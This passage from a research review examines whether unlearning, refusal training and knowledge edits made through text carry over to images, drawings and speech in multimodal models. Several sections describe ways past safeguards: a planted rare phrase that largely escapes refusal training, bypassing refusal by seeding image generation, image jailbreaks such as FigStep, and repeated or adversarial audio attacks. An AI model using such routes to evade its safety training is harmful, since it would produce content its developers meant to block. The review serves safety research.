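Chen, Deng and colleagues addressed this by adding a term called the prompt decoupling loss, which trains the model on the same questions with harmless pictures, using the original model's answers as targets. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the model has to use the picture to decide whether to answer. This cut the failure rate on harmless pictures to between 27% and 32%, while attack success stayed below 6%. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of 79.5%, but the largest in its main results is 72.7 percentage points.

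SafeEraser's main experiments don't include training on text alone, so they can't show whether the images were necessary. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) compares mixtures of training examples more directly, although it measures accuracy on a forget set (lower is better) rather than harmful replies. Unlearning from 341 image-only examples left accuracy at 35.5%, compared with 22.7% for a mixture of 200 examples, of which 150 were text and 50 combined images with text. The strongest mixtures were mainly text but usually included some image-text pairs. These results support Chakraborty and colleagues' view that text is an efficient way to unlearn, but not their conclusion that images add nothing.

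## Facts unlearned by name, then asked about through a picture

Text unlearning carries over to images much less well when it targets facts about people or places. After Qwen3-VL-8B unlearned such facts from written passages, its accuracy fell by up to 41% of the starting score on typed questions, but by no more than 14% on the same questions asked with a photograph.

A model can recall a singer's birthplace from her typed name or from a photograph, once it has recognised her. With a photograph, it links the face to the person and then the person to the birthplace, and unlearning could break either link. Breaking the link from face to person would stop the model answering questions about the photograph but not typed questions, while breaking the link from person to birthplace should stop both if both use it. The model may also have partly separate links to the birthplace from the written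 name and from the face.

### Tests with invented people

Early benchmarks used invented people, so researchers knew exactly what the model had learned about them. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, created 500 profiles with computer-generated faces and fine-tuned two models on them. They then used gradient ascent to make LLaVA-1.5 unlearn 5% of the profiles, once from text alone and once from images with text.

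On multiple-choice questions, each kind of training worked best on its own kind of question. When the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, text-only unlearning lowered scores more than image-and-text unlearning on both kinds. Some of this apparent advantage may be general damage. In the main results, gradient ascent cut multiple-choice accuracy from 51.7% to 44.4% on the people to forget, and almost as much, from 46.1% to 39.1%, on the people to remember. Text-only training also did more harm than image-and-text training to written answers about the people to remember. Liu, Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find out why the two kinds of training gave different results.

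Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UMU-Bench*, used 653 profiles, 500 of them invented, and wrote each fact both as a typed question and as a question with an image. Unlearning from text worked best on text tasks, unlearning from images with text worked best on image tasks, and mixing the two improved results on both. Training became unstable when Wang and colleagues gave nearly all the weight to one form.

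Unlearning results for invented people may not hold for real people. In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) warn that when a model learns facts about invented people in a short round of fine-tuning, it may store them in a small part of its weights. Unlearning could then work differently than it would for facts from the original training.

### Real people and places

UNLINK-VL avoids this problem by using facts that the models already knew. Its 250 targets include people, landmarks, organisations, countries, films and games, and the facts about them come from Wikidata, a public database. Liu and colleagues used one photograph of each target for unlearning and a different one for testing, so a model could not pass just by rejecting a picture it had trained on. The test has 11,906 direct questions about the targets and 20,351 questions about 500 related people and things that the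 model should still know.

The researchers tried gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and refusal tuning, each with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. For DPO, the preferred answer was a fluent passage with the facts changed. They tested these methods on two sizes of Qwen3-VL and on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which combines images and text differently. Their main results are for Qwen3-VL-8B.

NPO with full fine-tuning removed the most. The table shows its results on Qwen3-VL-8B. Each fall is a percentage of the starting score, so the first is (85.1 − 49.8) / 85.1, or 41%. "Related facts" are those the model should have kept.

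| Unlearned from | Tested with | Accuracy on targets (%) | Fall on targets | Fall on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Typed questions | 85.1 → 49.8 | 41% | 18% |
| Text | Photographs | 82.6 → 71.0 | 14% | 15% |
| Photographs and text | Photographs | 82.6 → 45.2 | 45% | 18% |
| Photographs and text | Typed questions | 85.1 → 62.9 | 26% | 15% |

About a third of the effect of text unlearning carried over to photographs, while nearly three fifths of the effect of image-and-text unlearning carried over to typed questions. The other three methods gave similar proportions with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, transfer was also weaker from text to photographs than in the other direction, including on the 32-billion-parameter model, which Liu and colleagues trained only that way.

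The last column shows that when the test used photographs, text unlearning lowered accuracy on related facts as much as on the targets, so the 14% fall may reflect general damage rather than forgetting of the targets. Gradient ascent was even less selective, with falls of 10% on the targets and 21% on related facts. With LoRA, NPO was slightly selective, lowering accuracy by 8.7% on the targets and 6.6% on related facts. Image-and-text unlearning was clearly selective on typed questions, lowering accuracy by 26% on the targets and 15% on related facts.

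After text unlearning with NPO, for example, the model said it didn't know the exact location when asked in text where Taylor Swift was born, but when shown her photograph, it answered "West Reading". Refusal tuning did better in this example, and the model declined to answer both forms of the question.

Most of the LoRA-trained models' scores on ten unrelated tests of general ability changed little, although gradient ascent cut accuracy on a science test from 74.3% to about 68.5%.

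### Paraphrases and two-step questions

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the forgetting held for less direct questions, using GPT-4o to reword every direct question about the targets. After text unlearning with NPO, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 55.6% of the reworded typed questions and 49.8% of the originals. Before unlearning, it had done slightly worse on the reworded questions (82.0% against 85.1%), so part of the forgetting was tied to the original wording.

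A further 3,398 questions required two facts in sequence, such as where a person was born and which state that town is in. Before unlearning, the model answered 69.7% of the typed two-step questions correctly, below its score on direct questions. After text unlearning, it answered 53.1% correctly, above its score on direct questions. The same reversal happened when both training and testing used photographs, with 50.7% correct on two-step questions and 45.2% on direct ones.

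This suggests the model could still use some facts that it no longer stated when asked. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two sets of questions don't match fact for fact, and the model may have learned or guessed some of the final answers without going through the first step.

Text unlearning had little effect when these indirect questions came with photographs. Accuracy fell by 13% of its starting value on the reworded questions and by 8% on the two-step ones.

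### Whether it matters how the model learned the fact

The results so far compare the form used in unlearning with the form used in testing. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a third factor, the form in which the model first learned the fact. They taught Gemma 3 4B the names of 100 invented people, either from photographs or from written descriptions of their appearance, and tested it on a new photograph and a new description of each person.

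Learning also transferred unevenly. In one set of experiments, models trained on descriptions of people named all of them from new descriptions but only about 35% from new photographs. Models trained on photographs named everyone from new photographs and 62% to 68% from descriptions. Larger models and more varied examples improved accuracy in both forms but did not make transfer more efficient. Prompting the model to recall what it had learned in the other form made no significant difference. Extra training on captioned pictures of similar invented people helped, but training on ordinary captioned photographs did not.

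Wen and colleagues made the model unlearn a name by training it to give a different one, because gradient ascent damaged the model too much. If the model had learned the names from descriptions, unlearning from descriptions lowered accuracy on both descriptions and photographs by a similar proportion. If it had learned them from photographs, unlearning from descriptions mainly affected descriptions, and the model could still name most of the people in photographs. Unlearning from photographs showed the same pattern, with the roles of photographs and descriptions reversed.

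This is strong evidence for invented people, because each model had learned the names in only one form. It doesn't straightforwardly explain the UNLINK-VL result. A model probably learns most birthplaces from text, so by this rule text unlearning should have lowered accuracy about as much on photograph questions as on typed ones, but the drop on photograph questions was only a third as large.

Naming a person from a photograph takes one link, from face to name, while giving their birthplace takes a second, from name to birthplace. Wen and colleagues found that models don't always join links they have learned separately. They taught a model to give a person's name from a description, and their favourite number from their name. It did each almost perfectly, but gave the right number from a description only 11% of the time. A model that had learned the names from photographs gave the right number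 for 65% of new photographs.

If models join links this unreliably, one that answers well from photographs may be using a more direct link from the face to the fact, formed during training on captioned pictures. Text unlearning could then break the link from the written name to the fact but leave the link from the face intact. This explanation would fit the UNLINK-VL results, but neither experiment tests it.

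### Forgetting a face but keeping the facts

Unlearning with images can fail in the opposite way. Guang and colleagues built PPU-Bench from facts that models had already learned about 500 public figures. Half of its 24,334 questions are text only, and half include an image. Each unlearning example pairs an image with a question and an answer. In one setting, the model had to forget everything about 30% of the people. In another, it had to forget only sensitive facts about each person. In a third, it had to forget only the facts that several language models selected for removal when prompted to take that person's point of view.

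The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy (%) on the facts to forget. The unlearning method is gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on these facts with ordinary training on the facts to keep.

| What the model had to forget | Questions with images | Typed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about 30% of the people | 60.4 → 14.0 | 60.0 → 62.3 |
| Sensitive facts about each person | 65.3 → 34.8 | 60.2 → 31.2 |
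| Facts chosen for each person | 62.5 → 58.9 | 57.5 → 52.7 |
| Facts chosen for each person, with a boundary term | 62.5 → 23.5 | 57.5 → 32.3 |

In the first row, the model failed most questions with images but answered typed questions as well as before. Guang and colleagues conclude that it had stopped identifying the people but still knew the facts. A model that can't recognise a face will fail every question about it, so training could produce this result without affecting anything else. When the researchers swapped the training photographs for new ones of the same people, the models recovered more in this setting than in the other two, so the loss of recognition depended partly on the particular pictures.

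That shortcut doesn't work when the model has to keep some facts about the same person, because it still needs to recognise the face. In the second row, accuracy fell by about half in both forms. This supports the idea that which link breaks depends partly on what the training examples distinguish, although the settings also differ in which facts they remove.

The third setting was harder, and gradient difference alone did little. The researchers then added a boundary term, which compares each fact to forget, f, with each fact to keep, r, about the same person:

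$$L_{boundary} = \operatorname{mean}\,\max\left(0,\; m - \left(\ell(f) - \ell(r)\right)\right)$$

Here ℓ is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens, so a higher ℓ means a less likely answer, and m is a margin of 1.5. If ℓ is 2.0 for the fact to forget and 1.0 for the fact to keep, the difference is 1.0 and the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero once the difference reaches 1.5. With this term, accuracy on the facts to forget fell sharply in both forms, and multiple-choice accuracy on the facts to keep stayed within a percentage point of its original level.

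Image-and-text unlearning partly carried over to typed questions in UNLINK-VL, but the PPU-Bench results are a reason to doubt that it generally does. Whether it carries over seems to depend on both the method and the model. In the first setting, NPO lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 60.4% to 50.7% with images and from 60.0% to 53.9% on typed questions. It lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 62.7% to 23.1% with images but hardly changed its accuracy on typed questions.

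Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to make models unlearn facts for both text and image inputs at once. They searched for one path of influential neurons through the layers for text inputs and another for inputs with images. They set these neurons' activations to zero, then retrained only those neurons with a variant of the unlearning method RMU.

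On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this method cut accuracy on questions about MLLMU-Bench's forgotten people from 39.2% to 4.8% when the questions included images, and from 49.6% to 9.6% when they were typed. An earlier method that prunes neurons one by one left the two scores at 36.0% and 30.8%. The new method also lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on typed questions about other people, from 47.2% to 36.8%. It worked less well on LLaVA-1.5, where the scores for forgotten people were still 38.4% with images and 36.8% on typed questions.

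These results are compatible with separate neurons for the text and image routes. But the method trained on both kinds of input, so its success on both doesn't establish this. Editing only one route and then testing the other would be more informative.

### Other ways to recover a person

A model that can't answer either a typed question or a photograph question about a person may still reveal information about that person in other ways. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 60 invented people, each with photographs, fingerprints, documents and relationships to others. After making the models forget five of these people, they asked for facts about each person, asked who a fact or document belonged to, and asked questions that required combining clues about relationships.

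On Qwen3-VL-4B, an unlearning method that updated only selected language weights lowered the model's accuracy on direct questions about the people it was meant to forget from 98.6% to 44.8%. Accuracy on the relationship questions rose from 71.1% to 75.6%. Before it was trained on these people, the model scored 24.4% on the relationship questions, so most of the 75.6% must have come from what it had learned about them.

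Sun and colleagues also cite the same method on the 8-billion-parameter model, but this is a weaker example. The model's score on relationship questions fell to 33.3%, close to the 28.9% scored by the model that had never seen these people, so on this measure it had forgotten nearly everything. But it had also lost much of what it should have kept, as its accuracy on direct questions about the other 55 people fell from 100% to 64%.

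Reversing a question often recovered the association. Sun and colleagues tested facts that a model could originally match to a person in both directions. After unlearning, the 4-billion-parameter model still gave the fact when asked about the person 40% of the time, and gave the person when asked about the fact 100% of the time. Some other models recovered more when asked about the person, so a tester needs to ask in both directions.

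The researchers also report that unlearning can make a model better at linking two records of the same person, which would be a new privacy risk. Their evidence is less convincing here. The correct answer to every linking question was yes, so a model that said yes more often would score higher without recognising anyone. On the 2-billion-parameter model, scores rose for both the forgotten people and the others, which is consistent with such a bias. On the 8-billion-parameter model, one method raised the score for forgotten people from 65.0% to 77.5% while lowering it for the others, which a general bias doesn't explain. But the scores move in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which implies 40 questions, so the rise is only five answers.

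Guessing affects direct questions too. Across 15 combinations of model and method, the models still gave the right gender for every person they were meant to forget, but the right identity number for only 31%. Identity numbers are unique but many people share a gender, so a correct gender is poor evidence that the model remembers someone.

None of the three options (updating the language weights, the vision weights or both) was consistently more effective than the others. On the 8-billion-parameter model, scores on questions asking for a fact were lowest after updating the language weights, while scores on questions asking for the person were lowest after updating the vision weights. The knowledge doesn't seem to be stored in one part of the model that a developer could reliably target.

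### Leaks in written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain a fact that the answer omits. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduced a benchmark for such leaks. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) then added reasoning steps to two existing benchmarks, including MLLMU-Bench, and scored leaks partly with rules and partly with a language model as judge.

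On LLaVA-1.5, NPO reduced the overlap between the model's final answers and the correct ones from 73.1 to 54.5 on a 100-point scale, but the score for leaks in the reasoning fell only from 98.9 to 86.9. The score for unsupported facts in the reasoning rose from 22.5 to 38.4. A test that checks only whether the correct birthplace is gone would count an invented birthplace as successful forgetting.

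R²MU, a method aimed at reasoning, reduced the overlap in final answers to 17.4, but the leak score was still 54.2. It also reduced the overlap on questions about other people from 68.9 to 19.4, so it damaged the model badly. The paper's own method trains the model to continue its reasoning without the private fact or an invented substitute. It lowered the leak score to 35.3 and left the overlap on questions about other people at 59.4.

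Li, Tan and colleagues had a narrower aim than most unlearning research. They wanted to stop the model from revealing private facts about a person when shown their photograph, while keeping the same facts available through typed questions. Someone might reasonably want this if their biography is public but they don't want strangers to identify them from a picture. By that standard, the result in the first row of the PPU-Bench table is close to a success, and it would be a side effect if the model also forgot the facts when asked in text.

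The researchers swapped the pictures to check that they had changed the link from the picture to the facts. On the other benchmark, the method cut the leak score from 50.3 to 7.4 with the correct picture, but only from 22.5 to 19.0 with a picture of someone else. With a blank picture, the score before unlearning was 15.5, so the model could produce some of these facts without using the picture.

### Why harmful behaviour transfers better than facts

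Balaji and colleagues found that text unlearning nearly eliminated harmful replies to FigStep images, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that it made several other image attacks much less successful. In UNLINK-VL, it barely changed the answers to questions asked with photographs. These experiments used different models, losses and tests, any of which could help explain the difference, but the results are still evidence against some explanations.

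The experiments on harmful behaviour explicitly trained the model to refuse, but that alone doesn't explain why their effects carried over better to images. UNLINK-VL also includes refusal tuning, which transferred to photographs no better than NPO. With full fine-tuning, refusal tuning lowered accuracy by 38% on typed questions and 12% on photograph questions. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference either, since transfer to photographs was weak with both.

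The test images may matter more, since a model can read the request in a FigStep picture but has to recognise the singer in a photograph. But this difference can't explain all the results, because text unlearning also worked against Jailbreak in Pieces, which conveys the harm through altered pixels, and often failed on pictures of text in other styles. A direct test would show the unlearned model a picture of the typed question, including the singer's name. If the model failed that question but still answered from her photograph, the difference would come from how it identifies her. UNLINK-VL doesn't settle this, because it compares only typed questions and photographs of the targets.

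Another possible explanation is that harmful requests have more in common with one another than facts do. To refuse requests on thousands of subjects, a model only has to detect that they are harmful and give the same response. To forget one singer's birthplace, it has to distinguish her from every other singer, and after text unlearning it may do so by her written name. The steering experiments support the part about refusal, because a refusal direction computed from text also made models refuse unsafe images. The shared decision boundary that Balaji and colleagues inferred would also fit, but they did not test it by changing activations. No comparable experiment has tested the part about facts. Researchers could compare the activations for a name and a face before and after text unlearning, then swap them to see whether the answer returns.

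The standards for success also differ. A model can do well on a test of harmful requests by refusing too broadly, and SafeEraser's models refused nearly all the same questions when they came with harmless pictures. On UNLINK-VL, suppressing too much would lower accuracy on the 20,351 questions about related facts. If broad suppression is what carries over to images, unlearning harmful behaviour seems to transfer better than unlearning facts partly because its test is more lenient. The current results can't show how much this matters, because SafeEraser's main experiments trained on images as well as text.

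Of the possible explanations, the form in which the model first learned the material has the best controlled evidence, but that evidence covers only the names of invented people. It could explain both results if models learn about harmful subjects mainly from text, and about famous people from text and captioned pictures together. Researchers could test this by extending Wen and colleagues' experiment. They would teach one model harmful instructions and personal facts, each in a known form, and then unlearn both from text with the same loss.

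## Facts edited in text, then asked about or drawn as pictures

Unlearning removes an answer, whereas a knowledge edit replaces it. Like unlearning, edits made through text often fail to carry over to pictures. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?*, tested ROME, a well-known editing method, on LLaVA-1.5. After an edit, the model gave the new answer to 97.8% of typed questions, but to only 30.6% of questions in which a picture replaced the subject's name.

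### How an edit changes a stored fact

ROME and its successor, MEMIT, are locate-and-edit methods. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris.

The locating step, called causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The capital of France is". In the first run, researchers record the activations and the probability of "Paris". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "France", which lowers that probability. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the recorded activations at one token position in a few neighbouring layers. If "Paris" becomes likely again, those layers carry information that recall depends on. In text models, this method mainly identifies the MLPs in the middle layers.

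The editing step treats a weight matrix W in one of these MLPs as a memory. The prompt produces a vector k, called a key, and the product Wk is the value that leads the model to write "Paris". To make the model write "Lyon", the editor searches for a value v* that has this effect, then adds a correction Δ to the weights. Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, give the correction for a single layer:

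$$\Delta = R\,k^{\top}\left(kk^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = v^{*} - Wk$$

R is the required change in the value, and λ is a constant that limits the size of the correction. When λ is close to zero, the new weights map k almost exactly to v*.

The same correction also shifts the value for any other input with key k′, by R multiplied by (k·k′)/(k·k), again with λ close to zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that k is (1, 2). A reworded question with key (2, 1) gets 80% of the change, and a question about Spain with key (2, −1) gets none. A map of France with the question "What is this country's capital?" might produce the key (3, −1), which gets 20%, perhaps too little to change the answer. A text edit therefore carries over to a picture only if the picture produces a similar key in the edited layer.

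MEMIT spreads the correction over several layers and can insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit, a later method, also confines the correction to directions that barely affect the model's other knowledge.

Researchers usually test an edit for three properties, and they can test all three without pictures. Reliability means that the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, and generality means that it also does so when the question is reworded. Locality means that unrelated answers stay the same, so the model should still say that the capital of Spain is Madrid.

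### Recognising a subject and recalling a fact about it

*MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a consistency test, which measures whether an edit made in one input form also holds in another. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi, who plays for Inter Miami, and answers that he plays for Liverpool. It may have recognised him and recalled the wrong team, or mistaken him for Alexis Mac Allister, a Liverpool player.

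If the model mistakes Messi for Mac Allister in the photograph, an editor could still get the right answer by changing the model's answer for Mac Allister's team to Inter Miami. This edit would pass a test that included only questions about the photograph. But the model still wouldn't recognise Messi, and it would now give the wrong team for Mac Allister.

MC-MKE therefore edits the link from picture to subject separately from the link from subject to fact. Unlearning can break the same two links. When an edit changes only a textual fact, such as Messi's team, the model should also name the new team when shown his photograph.

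The researchers tried 982 such text edits on two older models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. They used only facts that the models already answered correctly both when the subject was named and when it was pictured, so a failure to recognise the subject is unlikely to explain the results. They tested four editing methods, none of which was a locate-and-edit method.

After the last layer of its language model was fine-tuned, InstructBLIP gave the new answer to 99.5% of typed questions and 90.4% of those with photographs. But it answered only 4.0% of unrelated questions correctly, so it was probably giving the new answer to almost everything.

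Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers edited which subject the model recognised in a picture, then asked for a fact about the new subject, so repeating the trained answer would be wrong. The model named the new subject 98.5% of the time but gave the right fact only 9.1% of the time.

Another method, SERAC, keeps a separate edited model and uses a classifier to select the questions sent to that model. This raised accuracy on unrelated questions to 89.5%. The edited model here was the same fine-tuned one, so SERAC still scored 90.4% with photographs and 9.1% in the recognition experiment.

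IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On InstructBLIP, it scored 81.1% on typed questions, 73.7% with photographs and 94.2% on unrelated questions. This is the study's most convincing case of consistency, but the result didn't hold for MiniGPT-v2, where IKE scored 30.6% on typed questions and 21.2% with photographs.

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit for edits to what a model recognises in a picture. It reports that editing methods can reliably correct recognition without disturbing unrelated knowledge, but the correction seldom spreads to the model's other knowledge of the same concept.

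### Text edits tested with picture questions

Fang and colleagues tested ROME and four other methods on 1,324 examples. In one, they used text alone to change the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* from John Fowles to William Gibson, then showed the model a picture of the book and asked who wrote it. They also asked a similar question about a subject the edit should not have affected, such as who wrote another book. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 in per cent. MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

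| Method | New answer, typed question | New answer, picture question | Correct answer, picture of another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 46.1 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 57.9 |

The two methods whose edits transferred almost perfectly to pictures did badly on questions about other subjects. ROME did best on those questions but rarely changed the answer to a picture question. No method did well on both kinds of question, so a high score on picture questions alone doesn't show that the model has connected the picture with the edited fact.

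To find out why ROME's edits sometimes transferred, Fang and colleagues compared the MLP neurons that contributed most to the answers to a picture question and a typed question about the same subject. When at least 15% of the neurons for the picture question were also important for the typed one, ROME's edit changed the picture answer 75.7% of the time. When the overlap was 5% or less, it did so 1.5% of the time.

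The formula for the correction would predict this, since inputs that use different neurons probably produce different keys. But some of ROME's apparent failures could be failures to recognise the subject. If LLaVA-1.5 didn't recognise a book, it probably wouldn't use the neurons that store the book's author. Fang and colleagues chose pictures for their relevance to the subject but, unlike the MC-MKE researchers, don't describe checking that the model recognised it.

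Fine-tuning scored above 99% in both groups, and its answers depended less on the neurons involved in recognising the picture. Fang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates a shortcut from the wording of the question to the new answer. This shortcut would also explain why the fine-tuned model gave so many wrong answers about other subjects.

### Text updates tested with spoken questions

In *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on typed questions and answers about 14,267 facts, which is ordinary training rather than a locate-and-edit method. The model then answered 91.9% of the typed questions correctly, but only 15.2% when a synthetic voice read them aloud.

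Some of this gap may come from the prompts, since the typed questions used a plain question-and-answer format and the spoken ones used the model's usual audio format. The facts were also real, so the model may have known some of the 15.2% before the update, in which case even less of the new training carried over to speech.

The model hadn't simply misheard the questions. Hsu and colleagues compared its activations for the spoken and typed versions of a sample of 600 questions, after subtracting the average for each form. For 50.3% of the spoken questions, the closest typed question was the same question, compared with 0.17% by chance.

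A separate experiment with 1,000 facts tested a correction to a single activation, learned from one group of questions and applied to others. Accuracy on spoken questions rose from 21.9% to 62.2%. The correction had never been fitted to the test facts, so the answers must already have been in the model. Simply adding one fixed vector to every spoken question raised accuracy to 60.2%, so much of the problem in this experiment seems to be a shift common to all speech, like the one that images cause in refusal. On the full set of facts, though, the best correction reached only about 33%.

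*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) examined SpiritLM, a model that represents speech as discrete tokens. It found that the mechanisms the model uses to recall facts for typed questions only partly carry over to spoken ones.

Chung and colleagues traced spoken facts in Qwen2-Audio and found large effects in both the late layers of the speech encoder and the language model. They conclude that both parts store facts. The evidence for the encoder is weaker, because they added noise to the spoken subject at the start of the encoder. If the question is about the capital of France, restoring a later encoder layer may only recover the name "France", while the capital is still stored in the language model.

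The edits worked best when they changed both the encoder and the language model. The model then preferred the new answer 95.2% of the time, compared with 78.2% after editing one encoder layer and 79.7% after editing one language-model layer. The edits were computed and tested with spoken prompts, so the results don't show whether an edit computed from text prompts would carry over to speech.

### Drawing an edited fact

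Unified multimodal models understand and generate both text and images, using largely shared weights. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited such models through text, then typed requests for images. Because this tests image outputs rather than inputs, it doesn't show how an edited model would answer a question about a photograph.

The UniKE benchmark has 2,971 edit subjects. Of these, 964 concern visible attributes, such as colour or shape, and 2,007 concern relations, such as a person's occupation or a building's location. For example, an edit makes the model complete "The color of the apple is" with "blue". The researchers then ask for a picture of an apple without mentioning its colour, and a vision-language model judges whether the apple is blue.

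They tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a related method, PMET, on three models. Text success reached about 92% for relation edits on OmniGen2, but only 13.2% of the images for those edits showed the new fact. The best overall result for images was 18.5%, on BLIP3o, where text success was 76.3%. The table gives percentages for PMET. The last two columns show results when the edited model writes down what it knows about the subject before drawing it.

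| Model | New fact in text | New fact in image | New fact in written description | New fact in image after description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

Part of the gap between text and images comes from differences in prompt wording. To pass the text test, an edit only has to make the first token of the new answer the model's most likely next token, given the same prompt used to make the edit. When the researchers put the subject in a realistic scene and asked about the same attribute in text, success fell by roughly 70%. Image requests also differ from the original prompt, so some edits might have failed even if the model had answered in text.

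The main results also don't include how often the unedited models' images would pass the test by chance, or how often the models can draw the new fact when the request states it outright. Shape was the hardest attribute to draw, and a model that can't draw a cube-shaped watermelon on request will fail the test whether or not the edit reached its image generator.

### The bottleneck before the image generator

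In all three models, a language model converts the request into vectors, and a second network, a diffusion transformer, draws the image from them. An edit can change a typed answer just by changing the next word after "The color of the apple is". To change a picture, it has to alter the vectors for a request such as "a photo of an apple", which doesn't mention colour, and the altered vectors have to make the diffusion transformer draw the apple blue.

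Gao and colleagues measured how far editing moved the average vector that reaches the generator, using one minus the cosine similarity. For 100 PMET edits, the distance was 0.018 on Ovis-U1 and OmniGen2 and 0.031 on BLIP3o. When the model described the subject first, the distance rose to 0.154 on Ovis-U1, 0.092 on OmniGen2 and 0.064 on BLIP3o. Ovis-U1 had the largest increase in distance and the largest improvement in its images.

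A written description helps because it turns the edit into ordinary words. The generator has learned to draw from phrases such as "a blue apple", so it no longer depends on a faint change in the vectors for "apple". IKE probably transfers well to picture questions for a similar reason, because it states the new fact in the prompt.

However, any extra text would move the vectors, even text unrelated to the edit. A better comparison would use descriptions written by the unedited model. The improvement in the images is stronger evidence, since image requests never mention the new fact and the edited model writes the description.

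Gao and colleagues attribute part of the edit's weakness to the component that connects Ovis-U1's language model to its image generator. This component reduces each vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,536 and preserves about 35% of the edit's squared size, close to the 37.5% expected for a change in a random direction. But the edit changed the vectors by only 7.8% of their size before the component and, in a separate measurement, by 7.7% after it. The component therefore seems to shrink the edit no more than everything else, and most of the weakness must arise earlier.

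A larger change doesn't guarantee correct images either. On BLIP3o, editing changed the language model's output vectors by 52.7% of their size, yet fewer than one image in five showed the new fact. Stating the fact first hardly helped BLIP3o, possibly because it compresses each request into 64 vectors, which may lose some of the description. Even Ovis-U1 wrote the new fact only about half the time, and many of its images were still wrong when it did.

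### Models that can draw what they can't describe

A model can also draw something accurately from memory but describe it poorly. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. Another model graded the results against a list of details, and the researchers checked its grading. The descriptions got 45% of the details wrong, and the images 6%. When describing a Harry Potter poster, for instance, ChatGPT-5 gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added several characters who weren't on the poster.

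The grading somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers added invented characters and objects to the list after finding them in the outputs, and these errors occurred only in descriptions. Without those items, one round of grading still found 43 errors in the descriptions and 6 in the images, out of 122 details. The researchers also chose posters that ChatGPT-5 had probably memorised, so the gap may be smaller for less familiar pictures.

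They then trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories, but did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the same features. Training changed only the language model, so the knowledge needed to draw these people was in the same part that writes the answers.

The result is less surprising because the models were trained to draw the people but never to describe them. It still shows that sharing weights between text and images doesn't make knowledge available in both. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap when models learned names from only photographs or only descriptions.

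Aerni and colleagues argue that safety training can miss knowledge of this kind. They used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe images. They trained Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to the rare phrase "secondary balance units". Then they trained it to refuse requests that mentioned feet, including misspelled ones, and to accept requests for other pictures.

On average, the model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase. It never refused the requests for safe pictures. The rates varied a lot across three training runs, but the rare phrase produced fewer refusals in every run.

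All of these requests were typed, so the result shows that refusal depended on particular words, not that it failed for a new form of input. The researchers also planted the phrase themselves, so the experiment can't show how often such phrases appear in real training data. Still, a developer who trains refusals on a list of known terms could easily miss the slang people use to avoid filters.

Refusal training also suppressed the model's ability to draw feet without removing it. When the researchers started the image for the model, bypassing its decision to accept or refuse, it still drew recognisable feet. A test that counted only refusals of the ordinary word would not have detected this.

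## Refusal and unlearning when the request is spoken

Most audio-language models that refuse a typed request also refuse it when a clear voice reads it aloud. Refusal is much less reliable when an attacker can try hundreds of recordings of the same request, or can use the model's weights to compute noise that makes the model comply. A single attack success rate for "audio" is hard to interpret because it could refer to any of these cases.

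There is much less evidence on unlearning. Researchers have used spoken questions to make a model unlearn facts, but in published work no one seems to have made a model unlearn facts through text and then tested it with speech.

### The same words typed and read aloud

The simplest approach is to convert a written safety test to speech and compare a model's scores on the two versions. OpenAI did this in 2024 for GPT-4o's system card, or safety report. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did it for 12 models, including a December 2024 version of GPT-4o.

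The experiment used 246 harmful requests from four existing test sets, read by Google's speech synthesiser in a neutral voice with a US accent. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. People checked 180 of these judgements and disagreed with three. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Vectors" refers to the continuous design for taking in sound, and "codes" to the discrete one.

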